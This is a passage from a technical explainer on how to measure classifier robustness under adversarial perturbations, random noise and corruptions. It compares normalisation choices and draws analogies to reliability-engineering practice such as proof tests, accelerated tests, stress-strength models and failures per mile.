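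The area fell to 0.012, but this says nothing about robustness, since the detector was already failing at ε = 0. One can still split the original difference into two steps, from the version without the module to the one with copied gains, and from there to the version with the module:

0.347 − 0.384 = −0.037.

The arithmetic is exact, but both terms mostly measure the loss of detection and nearly cancel.

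The researchers then retrained only the final linear layer. Detection returned to 0.663, and the area rose to 0.388, 0.029 above the original version without the module (p about 0.08). This hints that smaller gains help against physical perturbations of fixed size. But the retrained detector agreed with the original on only 89% of the test recordings, so its decision rule had changed along with its gains. Neither this comparison nor the two original ones isolate the module's effect.

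#### Limits of the evidence

All the recordings come from a simplified linear model of a 14-node grid, and the quantum circuit ran in exact simulation. Clean accuracy was 71.8% with the module and 69.7% without it, where guessing would give 50%. On larger datasets generated the same way, logistic regression on simple summaries of change over time reached 79.2%. The attacks used only ten gradient steps with no random restarts, so the areas may be too high. The researchers designed the follow-up tests after seeing earlier results. The reversal is good evidence that the choice of normalisation can decide such a comparison, but little can be concluded from it about whether scaling modules protect real detectors.

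### Choosing the point for a claim

A test meant to support a claim about deployment should fix ε where the attacker or the environment acts. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) holds that the distance measure should reflect the effort or cost of changing a sample. By that standard, any protection that a detector gains by shrinking its angles is real and should count in its favour. The relevant comparison in the grid study is therefore the one at equal physical sizes, which did not establish a benefit.

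An attacker does not always act on the first array of numbers in a program. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that researchers often implicitly assume an attacker can edit the model's input features directly, which may be false for malware. A change to a malware detector's feature list may not correspond to any working program. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) asks researchers to state which changes to the real object are available, how they will test that it still works, and whether an analyst would find it plausible. Ma likewise calls his pixel attacks a stress test of the chosen pictures, not a model of a trader, because a trader can change prices but cannot directly edit the pixels drawn from them.

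Measuring a perturbation in the right place does not make the norm realistic. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) notes that shifting a picture by one pixel looks like a subtle change to a person but is a large perturbation in any of the usual norms. The paper also asks whether an attacker with a real goal would use small perturbations when simpler methods exist.

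Testing a claim about mechanism may require setting ε inside the model. To compare how well the later layers of two circuits tolerate disturbance, both circuits should receive the same disturbance at the point where those layers begin. The measured displacement is better here than a bound, and the result should state where the displacement was measured, because a change that is small at one point in a model can be large at another. *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (2020) describes an attack that changes pixels much more than PGD does but causes no large difference in the network's features.

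A robustness result for changes to an encoder's features can support a claim about raw inputs if the tester knows the most the encoder can enlarge a change. *REaaS* (2023) makes this conversion for customers who build classifiers on a provider's encoder. For example, if a customer's classifier provably keeps its prediction under feature changes of up to 0.6, and the encoder enlarges changes by at most a factor of 3, then the prediction also stays the same under raw input changes of up to 0.2.

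## Random noise and natural corruptions

In a worst-case test, an input fails if even one perturbation makes the model misclassify it. Sensor noise, blur and fog are not chosen to cause errors, so the model may classify the same input correctly on one occasion and incorrectly on the next. A test with random perturbations therefore measures how often the model fails.

### Gaussian noise near a flat boundary

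Suppose a correctly classified input lies at ℓ2 distance d from a flat decision boundary. Noise η adds an independent Gaussian value with mean zero and standard deviation σ to each of the D input values. Let u be the vector of length 1 that points from the input straight to the boundary. Only movement along u brings the input closer, and that movement is

u·η = u₁η₁ + … + u_Dη_D.

A weighted sum of independent Gaussian values is itself Gaussian. Its variance here is σ²(u₁² + … + u_D²), which equals σ² because u has length 1. The model fails when u·η reaches d, so

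failure probability = P(u·η ≥ d) = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, an input at distance 1 fails with probability Φ(−2) = 2.3%, and an input at distance 0.5 fails with probability Φ(−1) = 15.9%. Halving the distance makes failures seven times as frequent.

The sensor determines σ. The formula divides distance by σ because of how Gaussian noise behaves, not because the tester has scaled the noise to the model. Doubling σ for a model with twice the distance would hide the difference between the models, as own-margin normalisation does.

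Models can rank differently under random noise than under a worst-case attack. In the earlier example of two models with crossing curves, B had a robust accuracy of 50% at ε = 0.50 and A had 40%. If all their boundaries are flat and the inputs they already misclassify still count as wrong, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 leaves A with an expected accuracy of 75% and B with 68%. B's most robust inputs benefit little from being further from the boundary, since increasing the distance from 1.00 to 1.40 raises the chance that an input stays correctly classified only from 97.7% to 99.7%. B's two most fragile correct inputs stay correctly classified only 58% and 66% of the time.

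Noise can also correct an error. If a misclassified input lies at distance e on the wrong side of a flat boundary, noise moves it to the correct side with probability Φ(−e/σ). Accuracy under noise can therefore exceed clean accuracy, which cannot happen under a worst-case attack.

For other boundary shapes, the distance alone does not determine the failure probability. If an input lies midway between two parallel boundaries, each at distance 1, it fails 4.6% of the time at σ = 0.5, twice as often as with one boundary. If the nearest errors occupy only a narrow region, an input may fail far less often.

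### Why little of the noise points towards the boundary

The squared length of the noise is a sum of D squares, each with mean σ², so in high dimensions the noise has length close to σ√D. Its component along u, the direction to the boundary, still has standard deviation σ. That component is therefore typically only about 1/√D of the total length, and half the time it points away from the boundary.

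A CIFAR-10 picture has D = 3,072, so √D is about 55.4 and the share is 1.8%. Noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 27.7 but typically moves the picture only 0.5 along u. Anyone reporting a noise test should therefore state whether the noise size is the standard deviation per coordinate or the length of the whole perturbation.

The factor 1/√D depends on the coordinates varying independently. Suppose a change in lighting adds the same random amount, with standard deviation 0.01, to every value in the image. All such perturbations lie along one line. If u does too, the movement towards the boundary has standard deviation 0.01 × 55.4 = 0.55, and an input at distance 1 fails 3.6% of the time. Independent noise with the same σ would practically never make it fail. If u is at right angles to the line, the lighting change never causes an error.

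For Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ, the general formula has √(uᵀΣu), the standard deviation along u, in place of σ. The changes made by blur and fog also depend on the content of the picture, so testers apply them to test pictures and count the errors.

### Severity levels and corruption error

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet images at five severity levels each. Each level fixes a setting such as noise strength or blur width, regardless of the model's margin. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) still describes ImageNet-C as the typical test of robustness to common corruptions.

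The third level of fog and the third level of blur have no common unit of size. To combine them, Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. If E(s, c) is the error rate at severity s of corruption c, then

corruption error for c = Σₛ E(s, c) of the model / Σₛ E(s, c) of AlexNet.

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this ratio over all the corruptions. The relative version first subtracts each network's error on clean pictures:

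relative corruption error for c = Σₛ [E(s, c) − clean error] of the model / Σₛ [E(s, c) − clean error] of AlexNet.

Lower values are better for both. The table shows how they can disagree about two invented models, F and G, on a single corruption.

| Model | Clean error | Mean error under corruption | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
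| F | 20% | 50% | 62.5% | 75% |
| G | 35% | 56% | 70% | 52.5% |

F makes fewer errors than G on both clean and corrupted pictures, so it has the lower corruption error. G has the lower relative error because corruption adds 21 points to its error rate, compared with 30 for F. Like the survival rate under attack, relative error isolates the effect of the corruption, but F is the better choice for a user.

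Dividing each model's error by AlexNet's error on the same corruption cannot change how two models rank on that corruption, but it can change how they rank on an average over several corruptions. Suppose AlexNet has error rates of 80% on fog and 40% on blur, model H has 40% and 30%, and model J has 50% and 22%. H has the lower plain average, 35% against 36%. After division by AlexNet's error, J has the lower average, 58.75% against 62.5%, because each point of blur error now counts twice as much as a point of fog error.

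### Noise sized by the gap between classes

A tester who has no particular corruption in mind can take the noise size from the data. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, set the largest noise to half the smallest distance between two inputs of different classes:

ε_min = ½ · min ‖x_i − x_j‖ over all pairs with different classes.

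Regions of this radius around inputs of different classes do not overlap, so a classifier could in principle label every noisy copy correctly. The researchers draw noise uniformly from the region around each test input and compute the minimal separation corruption robustness,

MSCR = (accuracy under noise − clean accuracy) / clean accuracy.

They interpret a negative value as a loss of accuracy that a better classifier could avoid. The noise is random, so an MSCR of zero does not show that a model withstands every perturbation of size ε_min.

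The smallest ℓ∞ distance between classes across CIFAR-10's training and test images is 54/255, which gives ε_min = 27/255, or 0.106. Siedel and colleagues trained a wide residual network with different levels of uniform noise and averaged 20 runs for each level. The table gives results for six of them.

| Largest training noise | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under noise up to ε_min | MSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
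| 0 | 91.7% | 59.3% | −35.4% |
| 0.02 | 91.9% | 67.5% | −26.5% |
| 0.05 | 90.4% | 83.8% | −7.3% |
| 0.07 | 88.6% | 88.3% | −0.4% |
| 0.106 | 86.1% | 88.2% | +2.5% |
| 0.15 | 82.0% | 84.2% | +2.7% |

MSCR rises with the training noise, which the researchers take as evidence that it reflects robustness. But the network with the highest MSCR is four points less accurate on noisy pictures than the network trained with noise at 0.07, and almost seven points less accurate on clean ones. It ranks first because MSCR compares each network's accuracy on noisy pictures with its own accuracy on clean ones.

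The same reversal appears in their tests of random forests on 4,674 two-dimensional points. Each forest had 100 decision trees, and the results were averaged over 1,200 runs. The forest trained with the most noise had the highest MSCR, +0.09%, but an accuracy of 97.4% under the test noise. A forest trained with less noise had an MSCR of −0.06% and an accuracy of 99.7%.

The positive values are cases where noise corrects more errors than it causes. Siedel and colleagues' explanation is that misclassified inputs tend to lie closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones.

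They also concede that accuracy did not hold up below ε_min and then drop steeply above it, as it might have if class separation limited the models' accuracy. They conclude that other noise sizes can measure robustness too, and that a tester who knows which corruptions an application will meet should use those. ε_min also did not predict the amount of training noise that gave the best clean accuracy, which was nearly twice ε_min in two dimensions and less than a fifth of it on CIFAR-10.

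#### The largest feasible radius

A perturbation half the size of the gap between classes may already be too large for worst-case training. In *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones find, for each picture, the *d* nearest pictures from another class, where *d* is the number of input dimensions. They then measure the distance from the original picture to the closest weighted average of those pictures. Their radius R* is the smallest such distance in the dataset.

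Suppose an input lies at (0, 0) and its two nearest neighbours from the other class lie at (−3, 1) and (3, 1). Each neighbour is 3.16 away, and half that distance is 1.58. But their average, (0, 1), is only 1 away. If that average belongs to the other class, or to no class, a radius of 1.58 is too large.

On CIFAR-10, half the smallest gap is 1.375 in ℓ2, but R* is only 0.578. On MNIST, R* is 1.654, which is larger than half the gap, 1.199, so mixtures give no reason to lower the limit there. Kienitz and colleagues found that most CIFAR-10 mixtures closer than half the gap were heavily blurred versions of the original picture, with no recognisable object. Training a network to give these blurred images the original label therefore adds label noise. The customary ℓ2 size of 0.5 is just below the CIFAR-10 limit of 0.578. Changing 340 values by 8/255, the customary ℓ∞ size, is enough to exceed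 that limit.

Adding a broader set of mixtures to the training set, with the original labels, lowered accuracy on clean test pictures. Each mixture was closer to its original picture than half the distance between that picture and its nearest neighbour from the other class. Accuracy under Gaussian noise rose from 52.1% to 60.0%, so a test that used only noise would have shown an improvement, but accuracy under defocus blur fell from 69.1% to 64.7%.

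R* is a suitable limit for worst-case perturbations but a poor one for the length of random noise. Gaussian noise of length 0.578 changes each value in a CIFAR-10 image by less than three brightness levels on average, and very little of the noise points towards any mixture.

#### When one pair sets the scale

CIFAR-10 contains about 1.6 billion pairs of pictures from different classes, and a single pair determines ε_min. If the dataset contained two copies of one picture with different labels, the smallest distance would be zero. The test would then add no noise, and every model would have an MSCR of zero.

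A near-duplicate would do almost as much damage. If two pictures with different labels differed by at most 5 brightness levels, ε_min would be about 0.01. Siedel and colleagues also measured accuracy at that noise size, and their figures give an MSCR of −0.25% for the network trained without noise and between 0.01% and 0.05% for the other five in the table. The network trained with noise of size 0.15 would drop from first place to fifth, even though the networks were the same.

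R* is also a minimum, so it has the same weakness. Kienitz and colleagues removed two mislabelled pictures from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, before computing it. Adding data can lower the minimum but not raise it. Risse and colleagues found a smallest gap of 0.27 in a sample of CIFAR-10 and 0.21 in the full dataset, so the full dataset gives a milder test of the same task.

A tester can inspect the closest pairs for wrong labels before using their distance, or replace the minimum with a low percentile of the distances, which one pair can barely affect. With a percentile, however, some of the noisy regions may overlap, and the loss of accuracy may become unavoidable. Even a badly chosen ε_min is a shared normaliser, so every model is tested with the same noise.

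### Changes in rank under noise

Kim and colleagues measure robustness by how a model's position changes among many others. At noise severity τ,

rank difference = rank by accuracy at severity τ − rank by clean accuracy.

A negative value means the model has moved up. They applied this to 1,174 pretrained image classifiers on ImageNet, using Gaussian noise with a standard deviation between 0.2 and 0.44 of the full pixel range. The table shows five vision transformers, which divide a picture into square patches before processing it. The largest was also trained on a bigger dataset first.

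| Transformer | Patch width | Picture width | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under noise | Rank | Rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 16 | 224 | 78.84% | 59.22% | 885 → 547 | −338 |
| Small | 16 | 384 | 81.12% | 56.59% | 673 → 613 | −60 |
| Base | 16 | 224 | 79.15% | 62.21% | 862 → 487 | −375 |
| Base | 32 | 224 | 74.90% | 58.44% | 1075 → 569 | −506 |
| Large | 16 | 384 | 87.08% | 76.23% | 59 → 61 | +2 |

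To explain the changes, the researchers assume that accuracy falls roughly in a straight line as noise increases. If model i has clean accuracy p_i and loses ρ_i points per unit of severity, two models swap places at

τ* = (p_i − p_j) / (ρ_i − ρ_j).

Of the two small transformers, the one for larger pictures starts 2.28 points ahead but loses 24.53 points under the tested noise, compared with 19.62 for the other. If both scores fell linearly with the severity of the noise, they would be equal at 2.28/(24.53 − 19.62) = 0.46 of the tested severity. The main experiment used only one range of noise, so it does not show whether the real curves cross there.

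The rank difference can favour a model that is less accurate in both tests. The base model with patches of width 16 is about four points more accurate than the one with patches of width 32, both with and without noise, but the second has the better rank difference because it started lower in the ranking. The large model loses only 10.9 points, the least in the table, but has the worst rank difference. It began in 59th place, so it could climb at most 58 places.

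Rank also depends on how close the models' scores are. On clean pictures, the models in 862nd and 885th place differ by only 0.31 points. Kim and colleagues therefore advise against reading much into a single value, and compare pairs of models that differ in one design choice. Even in such a pair, the model with the better rank difference may be less accurate under noise, as is the case with the base models.

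Based on these comparisons, they recommend larger patches and smaller images for resisting Gaussian noise. Part of the reason is that averaging reduces independent noise. The mean of a k × k block of pixels has noise of standard deviation σ/k, so doubling the block's width halves the noise.

They also found that input rescaling affects accuracy under noise. Transformers from the CLIP family, which learned from pictures paired with text, usually divide pixel values by about 0.27, while many other transformers divide by 0.5, so the same raw noise is almost twice as large when it reaches a CLIP network. Fine-tuning one CLIP model on pictures of pets with the larger divisor instead raised its test accuracy under noise from 70.2% to 77.3%.

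### Fitting a curve to the error

Testing a model at many noise levels avoids having to choose a single severity. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) increase Gaussian noise in steps of 0.01 from σ = 0 to σ = 1, measured in standard deviations of each input feature. At each level they draw the noise repeatedly and estimate an upper limit that the model's squared error stays below with 95% probability. They express this limit as a multiple of the error without noise.

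They then fit a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve often used to describe growth:

f(σ) = m + (a − m) · exp(−exp(−b(σ − c))).

Here m and a are the curve's lower and upper levels, b controls how steeply it rises, and c is the noise level at which it rises fastest. The curves explained more than 99% of the variation on each of the five datasets (R² > 0.99).

To compare curves, Levene and Harris remove m and a, which leaves exp(−exp(−b(σ − c))), a curve between 0 and 1. Two such curves cross at

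σ* = (b_i c_i − b_j c_j) / (b_i − b_j).

The robustness index for a pair of datasets is the share of the range from 0 to 1 over which one dataset's curve lies below the other's. For example, the curves for a breast-cancer dataset and a heart-disease dataset cross at 0.329. The breast-cancer curve is lower from there to 1, so its index against heart disease is 0.671. A dataset's overall index is the average of its indices against all the other datasets.

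| Dataset | Overall index | Noise level at which the error doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from cancer | 0.987 | 0.055 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 0.663 | 0.073 |
| Breast cancer | 0.404 | 0.303 |
| Heart disease | 0.276 | not reached by σ = 1 |
| MNIST | 0.171 | 0.153 |

The cancer-deaths dataset ranks first, although the model's error doubles sooner there than on any other dataset. By σ = 1 the fitted error is about 94 times its starting value, but the curve is far below its upper level of 242, so it rises late relative to that level. The heart-disease model ranks fourth even though its error never doubles. Removing a and m discards the size of the response, much as own-margin normalisation does.

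Dividing by the noise-free error also penalises accurate models. Levene and Harris measure classification error by the squared gap between predicted probabilities and the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The MNIST model starts at 0.014, so its error has doubled at 0.027. Even without noise, the heart-disease model's error is 0.106, almost four times that doubled figure. The study compares datasets rather than rival models for one task. The two datasets at the top of the table contain only 31 examples each, and the researchers used the same examples for training and testing.

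### Batch normalisation and sudden losses

Two network designs can respond differently as noise increases. In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) compared otherwise matching networks with and without batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales each feature using its values across a group of inputs. They trained the networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and gave every perturbation a length of σ√(28·28) = 28σ before clipping pixels to the valid range.

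The batch-normalised networks often stayed accurate at low noise but lost accuracy sharply once the noise passed a moderate level. The networks without batch normalisation tended to decline more gradually. The difference was clearest on MNIST. A test at a single low noise level could therefore miss the weakness of the batch-normalised networks, and their accuracy curves may cross those of the other networks, as curves can under worst-case attack.

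Soleymani and colleagues also prove that batch normalisation can make a network extremely sensitive to some input changes. In networks they construct for the proof, the Lipschitz constant grows exponentially with depth even though no weight matrix enlarges its input. That result concerns specially chosen pairs of inputs. When they sampled random nearby pairs instead, sensitivity barely grew with depth, so the proof alone does not explain the losses under random noise.

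Their proposed explanation is that natural pictures, viewed as matrices, contain only a few strong patterns of rows and columns, and that batch normalisation amplifies noise that adds new patterns. In support, they found that noise confined to a picture's existing patterns did less damage than independent pixel noise of the same length. But adding the same random row to every row of the picture, or the same random column to every column, also caused early losses. This noise often left the number of strong patterns unchanged or reduced it.

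Row and column noise may cause errors in another way, by concentrating its length in few directions, as the lighting change did. Adding the same random values, with standard deviation σ, to all 28 rows can produce movement towards a flat boundary with a standard deviation of up to √28 · σ, or 5.3σ. For a boundary at distance 1 and σ = 0.5, this could raise the failure probability from 2.3% to 35%.

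## Load, strength and safety margins in reliability testing

Reliability engineers expose products to loads such as weight, voltage, heat and vibration. A product's strength is the largest load it withstands without failing. To compare two products, engineers usually take the load from a specification, a rating or the conditions of use. They sometimes scale a load to a product's own strength, but not when they want to find out which product is stronger.

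Before any test, someone has to decide what counts as a failure. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of a handbook from the US standards institute, leaves this decision to the reliability engineer and the customer. A classifier's tester must also decide, for example, whether it is a failure when a perturbation makes a network mistake one breed of dog for another.

### What the load is divided by

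| Practice | Divisor | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof test | Rated or working load | A standard, a regulator or the buyer |
| Test to failure | Design load, applied to the measured strength afterwards | The designer |
| Step-stress test | Rated load or normal stress | The manufacturer or the conditions of use |
| Accelerated life test | Stress in normal use | The conditions of use |
| Highly accelerated limit test | None, though engineers may compare the limit with the specification | The specification |
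| Derating | Rated limit of the component | The component's manufacturer |
| Failures per unit of exposure | Miles, hours or uses, applied to the number of failures | Records of use |

In a proof test, every item must withstand a set load, usually somewhat above its working load. A hoist rated for 2 tonnes might have to lift 2.5 tonnes, 1.25 times its rating. A hoist that would break at 2.6 tonnes and one that would hold 10 tonnes both pass.

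A test to failure measures an item's strength by raising the load until the item breaks. Because the test destroys the item, engineers test only a sample. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) defines the safety factor as the largest load that does not cause failure divided by the load for which the system was designed. The safety margin is the difference between these two loads. If a hoist designed for 2 tonnes holds up to 6, its safety factor is 3 and its safety margin is 4 tonnes.

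A step-stress test raises the load in steps and holds each step for a set time. Suppose a part survives 100 hours at its rated load and 100 hours at 1.2 times the rated load, then fails after 30 hours at 1.4 times. A new part tested only at the highest load might last longer than 30 hours, because the earlier steps may have used up some of the first part's life. To interpret the result, engineers need a model of how damage accumulates.

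Derating is the design practice of keeping the stress on a component below its specified or proven capability. A capacitor rated for 50 volts in a 30-volt circuit has a stress ratio of 0.6, and the design organisation decides whether that is low enough. The rating applies to the type of capacitor, so the ratio is 0.6 even if this particular capacitor could withstand 120 volts. The US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) treats derating separately for electronic parts and for mechanical and structural ones.

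### Accelerated tests

Many products last too long for a manufacturer to wait for them to fail in normal use. The *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 2* describes accelerated life testing, in which engineers apply more severe stresses than those of normal use and extrapolate the results to normal stress levels.

They can also run the product more often. NIST gives the example of fuel pumps that operate for 800 hours a year and have failed by time t with probability

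F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/8,000)^1.5), with t in hours.

About 30% of the pumps fail within five years, or 4,000 hours of use. A pump that runs day and night reaches 4,000 hours in 167 days. ReliaSoft's *Accelerated Life Testing Data Analysis Reference* calls this usage-rate acceleration and distinguishes it from overstress acceleration, which raises the stress itself.

The results of an overstress test must be converted to estimate a product's life at normal stress. ReliaSoft's *Quantitative Accelerated Life Testing Data Analysis* defines the acceleration factor as a number that relates a product's life at the test stress to its life at the normal stress. If a higher fuel pressure made the pumps fail ten times as fast, 30% would fail within 400 hours instead of 4,000, and the factor would be 10.

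Engineers often have to estimate this factor without seeing any failures at the normal stress. Suppose the median life of a component is 1,000 hours at twice the normal voltage and 125 hours at four times. If every doubling divides life by eight, the median life at the normal voltage is 8,000 hours. Maghsoodloo (2014), citing a textbook by Elsayed, explains that such tests assume components fail by the same mechanism as in normal operation, apart from a multiplicative factor. If the highest voltage melts a part that never melts in use, the 125-hour figure can't be used to estimate normal life.

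In highly accelerated limit tests, engineers raise vibration, temperature cycling or other stresses until something breaks, then look for the root cause and judge whether the same failure could occur in use. ReliaSoft notes that qualitative tests of this kind do not measure reliability under normal conditions. Similarly, an attack with a very large ε can reveal a weakness, but the tester must check whether the perturbed picture still shows its original class and could occur in practice.

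In their September 2026 review, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie apply accelerated testing to AI. Drawing on earlier work by Hong and colleagues, they describe tests that increase the number of tasks, corrupt the input data, or make the environment harsher, for example with bad weather or faulty software tools. Adversarial perturbations are one way to corrupt the input. The purpose of the tests is to find out how performance degrades and whether operators can detect, contain and recover from failures.

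In one reported case, researchers attacked a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM and PGD at planned perturbation sizes while retraining it. They counted misclassifications and fitted a model of the kind that software engineers use to track the discovery of defects. The model fitted better when it included the perturbation size ε, the mix of attacks and the learning rate. Here ε is the stress, measured in the units of the input. The results show how robustness changed with retraining. Estimating a failure rate in service would also require knowing which perturbations the network meets there.

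No established acceleration factor converts failures at a large ε into failures at a small one. Even a ranking of classifiers at a large ε may not hold at a small one. For example, the robustness curves of Ding and colleagues' networks trained at 8/255 and 16/255 crossed.

Gaussian noise near a flat boundary comes closer to a true accelerated test, because the distance to the boundary then determines the failure probability. An input five standard deviations from the boundary fails about once in 3.5 million noisy trials, too rarely to observe in an ordinary test. A minimum-norm attack may find that distance with a few hundred passes through the network. Converting the distance to a failure probability depends on the boundary being flat, just as the engineer's extrapolation depends on the failure mechanism staying the same.

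### When load and strength both vary

Two items of the same design rarely have exactly the same strength, and the load changes from one use to the next. The stress–strength model treats both as random. If S is the strength and L the load, the item survives when its strength exceeds the load:

reliability = P(S > L).

At one particular load l, the reliability is P(S > l), the share of items stronger than l. If load and strength are independent, averaging over the loads gives

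reliability = ∫ P(S > l) · f_L(l) dl,

where f_L is the probability density of the load.

With normal distributions, the integral has a simple answer. The difference S − L is also normal, its mean is μ_S − μ_L, and its variance is σ_S² + σ_L² because the variances of independent quantities add. The item fails when S − L is zero or less, so

failure probability = Φ(−(μ_S − μ_L) / √(σ_S² + σ_L²)).

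Suppose the load has mean 60 and standard deviation 10. Two designs each have a mean strength of 100, but the second's strength varies more.

| | Design 1 | Design 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of strength | 10 | 25 |
| Safety factor, from means | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Safety margin, from means | 40 | 40 |
| Combined standard deviation | √200 = 14.1 | √725 = 26.9 |
| Margin divided by combined deviation | 2.83 | 1.49 |
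| Failure probability | 0.2% | 6.9% |

The second design fails almost 30 times as often as the first, although it has the same safety factor and safety margin. About 5.5% of its items are weaker than the average load, compared with 0.003% for the first design. Neither the ratio of the means nor their difference determines reliability.

A proof test can remove the weak items. If the manufacturer tests every item of the second design at a load of 80, about 21% fail and must be scrapped. As long as the test does not damage the rest, their failure probability in use is about 0.14%, lower than that of the first design without a proof test.

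### Translating the terms to classifiers

The population in a robustness test is many inputs to one model, whereas in a product test it is usually many copies of one design. Each input has its own strength, which is its distance from the model's decision boundary. A manufacturer can scrap the copies that fail a proof test, but a tester cannot remove the inputs that fail, because users will keep sending similar ones.

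Accuracy at a fixed ε resembles the result of a proof test, since every input faces the same perturbation limit and the tester counts how many are still classified correctly. A minimum-norm attack resembles a test to failure, such as pulling a steel rod to find the load at which it breaks, except that a successful attack gives only an upper bound on the input's strength.

The robustness curve is the survival function of strength. NIST defines the survival function as the probability that a unit survives beyond time t, and here ε takes the place of t. Inputs that the model misclassifies without any perturbation are like products that leave the factory defective.

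NIST's failure rate, which measures how fast the units that have survived so far are failing, also has a counterpart for classifiers. Of the two models whose curves crossed earlier, B has the lower accuracy at ε = 0.25 but a much lower failure rate between 0.25 and 0.50, where it loses one of its six remaining inputs while A loses five of its nine.

An input's safety factor is its boundary distance divided by a specified ε. At ε = 0.25, the median distances of A and B over their correct inputs give safety factors of 2.0 and 2.8. However, A classifies 90% of all inputs correctly under perturbations of that size and B only 60%, because B's distances vary more. The two product designs showed the same effect.

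When two robustness curves cross, which model is more reliable can depend on the distribution of the load. The table gives two invented environments. In both, an attacker finds the worst direction but can use only the perturbation size shown.

| Environment | Size 0.25 | Size 0.50 | Size 0.75 | A's reliability | B's reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly small perturbations | 70% of cases | 20% | 10% | 71% | 56% |
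| Mostly large perturbations | 20% of cases | 30% | 50% | 30% | 47% |

The first entry for reliability is 0.7 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% + 0.1 × 0% = 71%. The area under a robustness curve from 0 to E, divided by E, is the same kind of average, with all sizes up to E equally likely. A tester who ranks models by area therefore assumes this distribution of loads, even if no one has measured it. The Gaussian formula for random noise and a flat boundary is a special case of the stress–strength model, with a fixed strength d and a load of mean zero.

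Varshney translates the safety factor differently. His version concerns uncertainty about the conditions in which a model will work, such as how often each class occurs. For each possible condition θ, he compares the model's expected loss R(h, θ) with R*(θ), the loss of the best model for that condition. A designer then limits the largest value of

R(h, θ) / R*(θ) or R(h, θ) − R*(θ).

The divisor R*(θ) is the same for every model under a given condition, but models can still rank differently by ratio than by difference. Suppose the best models have error rates of 1% in clear weather and 10% in fog, while model T has 3% and 12%, and model U has 2% and 16%. T's largest ratio is 3 and U's is 2, so U ranks as safer by this measure. By difference, T ranks as safer because it is never more than 2 percentage points worse than the best model, while U is 6 points worse in fog.

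### When engineers scale a load to strength

Fatigue researchers often divide a material's fatigue limit, the highest repeated stress it survives more or less indefinitely, by the stress that breaks it in a single pull. The single pull destroys the specimen, so they measure the two stresses on different specimens of the same material.

Suppose steel P breaks at a stress of 400 and has a fatigue limit of 200, while steel Q breaks at 1,000 and has a fatigue limit of 400. The ratio of fatigue limit to breaking stress is 0.5 for P and 0.4 for Q. P therefore keeps a larger share of its strength under repeated loading, which may interest someone studying how fatigue works. But a designer who needs a part to carry a repeated stress of 300 has to choose Q, because that stress is above P's fatigue limit.

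Manufacturers also use measured limits to set the stress for screening new units. They first run a highly accelerated limit test on a few units, then choose a screening stress below the measured limit to expose manufacturing defects without damaging sound units. Because a stronger product may get a harsher screen, pass rates do not show which of two products is stronger.

Derating looks more like own-margin normalisation, because the manufacturer bases a component's rating on what that type of component can withstand. But engineers can either measure the ratio of load to strength under a fixed load or hold the ratio itself fixed. If capacitors rated for 50 and 100 volts both receive 30 volts, the ratios are 0.6 and 0.3, and the stronger capacitor scores better. If a tester instead holds the ratio at 0.6, the capacitors receive 30 and 60 volts, and the result no longer reflects the stronger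 one's advantage.

The same distinction applies to classifiers A and C from the earlier example, where C had twice A's boundary distance on every input. Dividing a common ε by each classifier's median distance gives C half of A's ratio, which correctly shows that C has the larger safety margin. Testing both at the same ratio makes them look equally robust.

In the stress–strength model, comparing products at a constant ratio of load to strength can hide an improvement. Suppose a new design doubles both the mean and the standard deviation of the first design's strength, to 200 and 20. Under the original load, its failure probability is less than one in a billion. If the tester also doubles the load, to mean 120 and standard deviation 20, the failure probability returns to 0.2%. The test then shows no improvement, although customers would still benefit from the stronger design.

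### Failures per mile

Engineers often have to compare products that have been in use for different lengths of time. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with self-driving cars tested on California roads from December 2017 to November 2019. They count a disengagement, in which a car leaves autonomous mode, as a failure. The mileage column below is calculated from their disengagement counts and rates.

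| Company | Disengagements | Approximate miles | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Estimated monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.7 million | 0.083 | −2.1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.3 million | 0.120 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 190,000 | 0.225 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 100,000 | 0.593 | +0.8% |

Waymo has the most disengagements but the lowest rate. The trends also need careful interpretation, because monthly counts can vary more than simple models allow. In the simplest model for counts, the variance equals the mean, but the variance of Waymo's monthly counts was about twice their mean. When Pan and colleagues allowed for the extra variation, they could not distinguish Waymo's decline from no change, while the declines for Cruise and Pony AI remained clear.

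Dividing disengagements by miles preserves the differences between the companies, because a mile is the same length for every car. If an analyst instead tested each company over the distance its own cars typically drive between disengagements (about 12,000 miles for Waymo and 1,700 for Zoox), every company would average one disengagement per test. Scaling ε to each model's margin hides the differences between models in the same way.

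Miles are an imperfect measure of exposure, since a mile in a busy city is harder to drive than a mile on an empty road. Disengagement counts also don't measure crashes, and they leave out dangerous behaviour that did not end in a takeover. Pan and colleagues suggest measuring other AI systems' exposure in hours of work or numbers of tool calls. They warn that collections of incident reports cannot give failure rates without a measure of exposure.

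### Operational profiles

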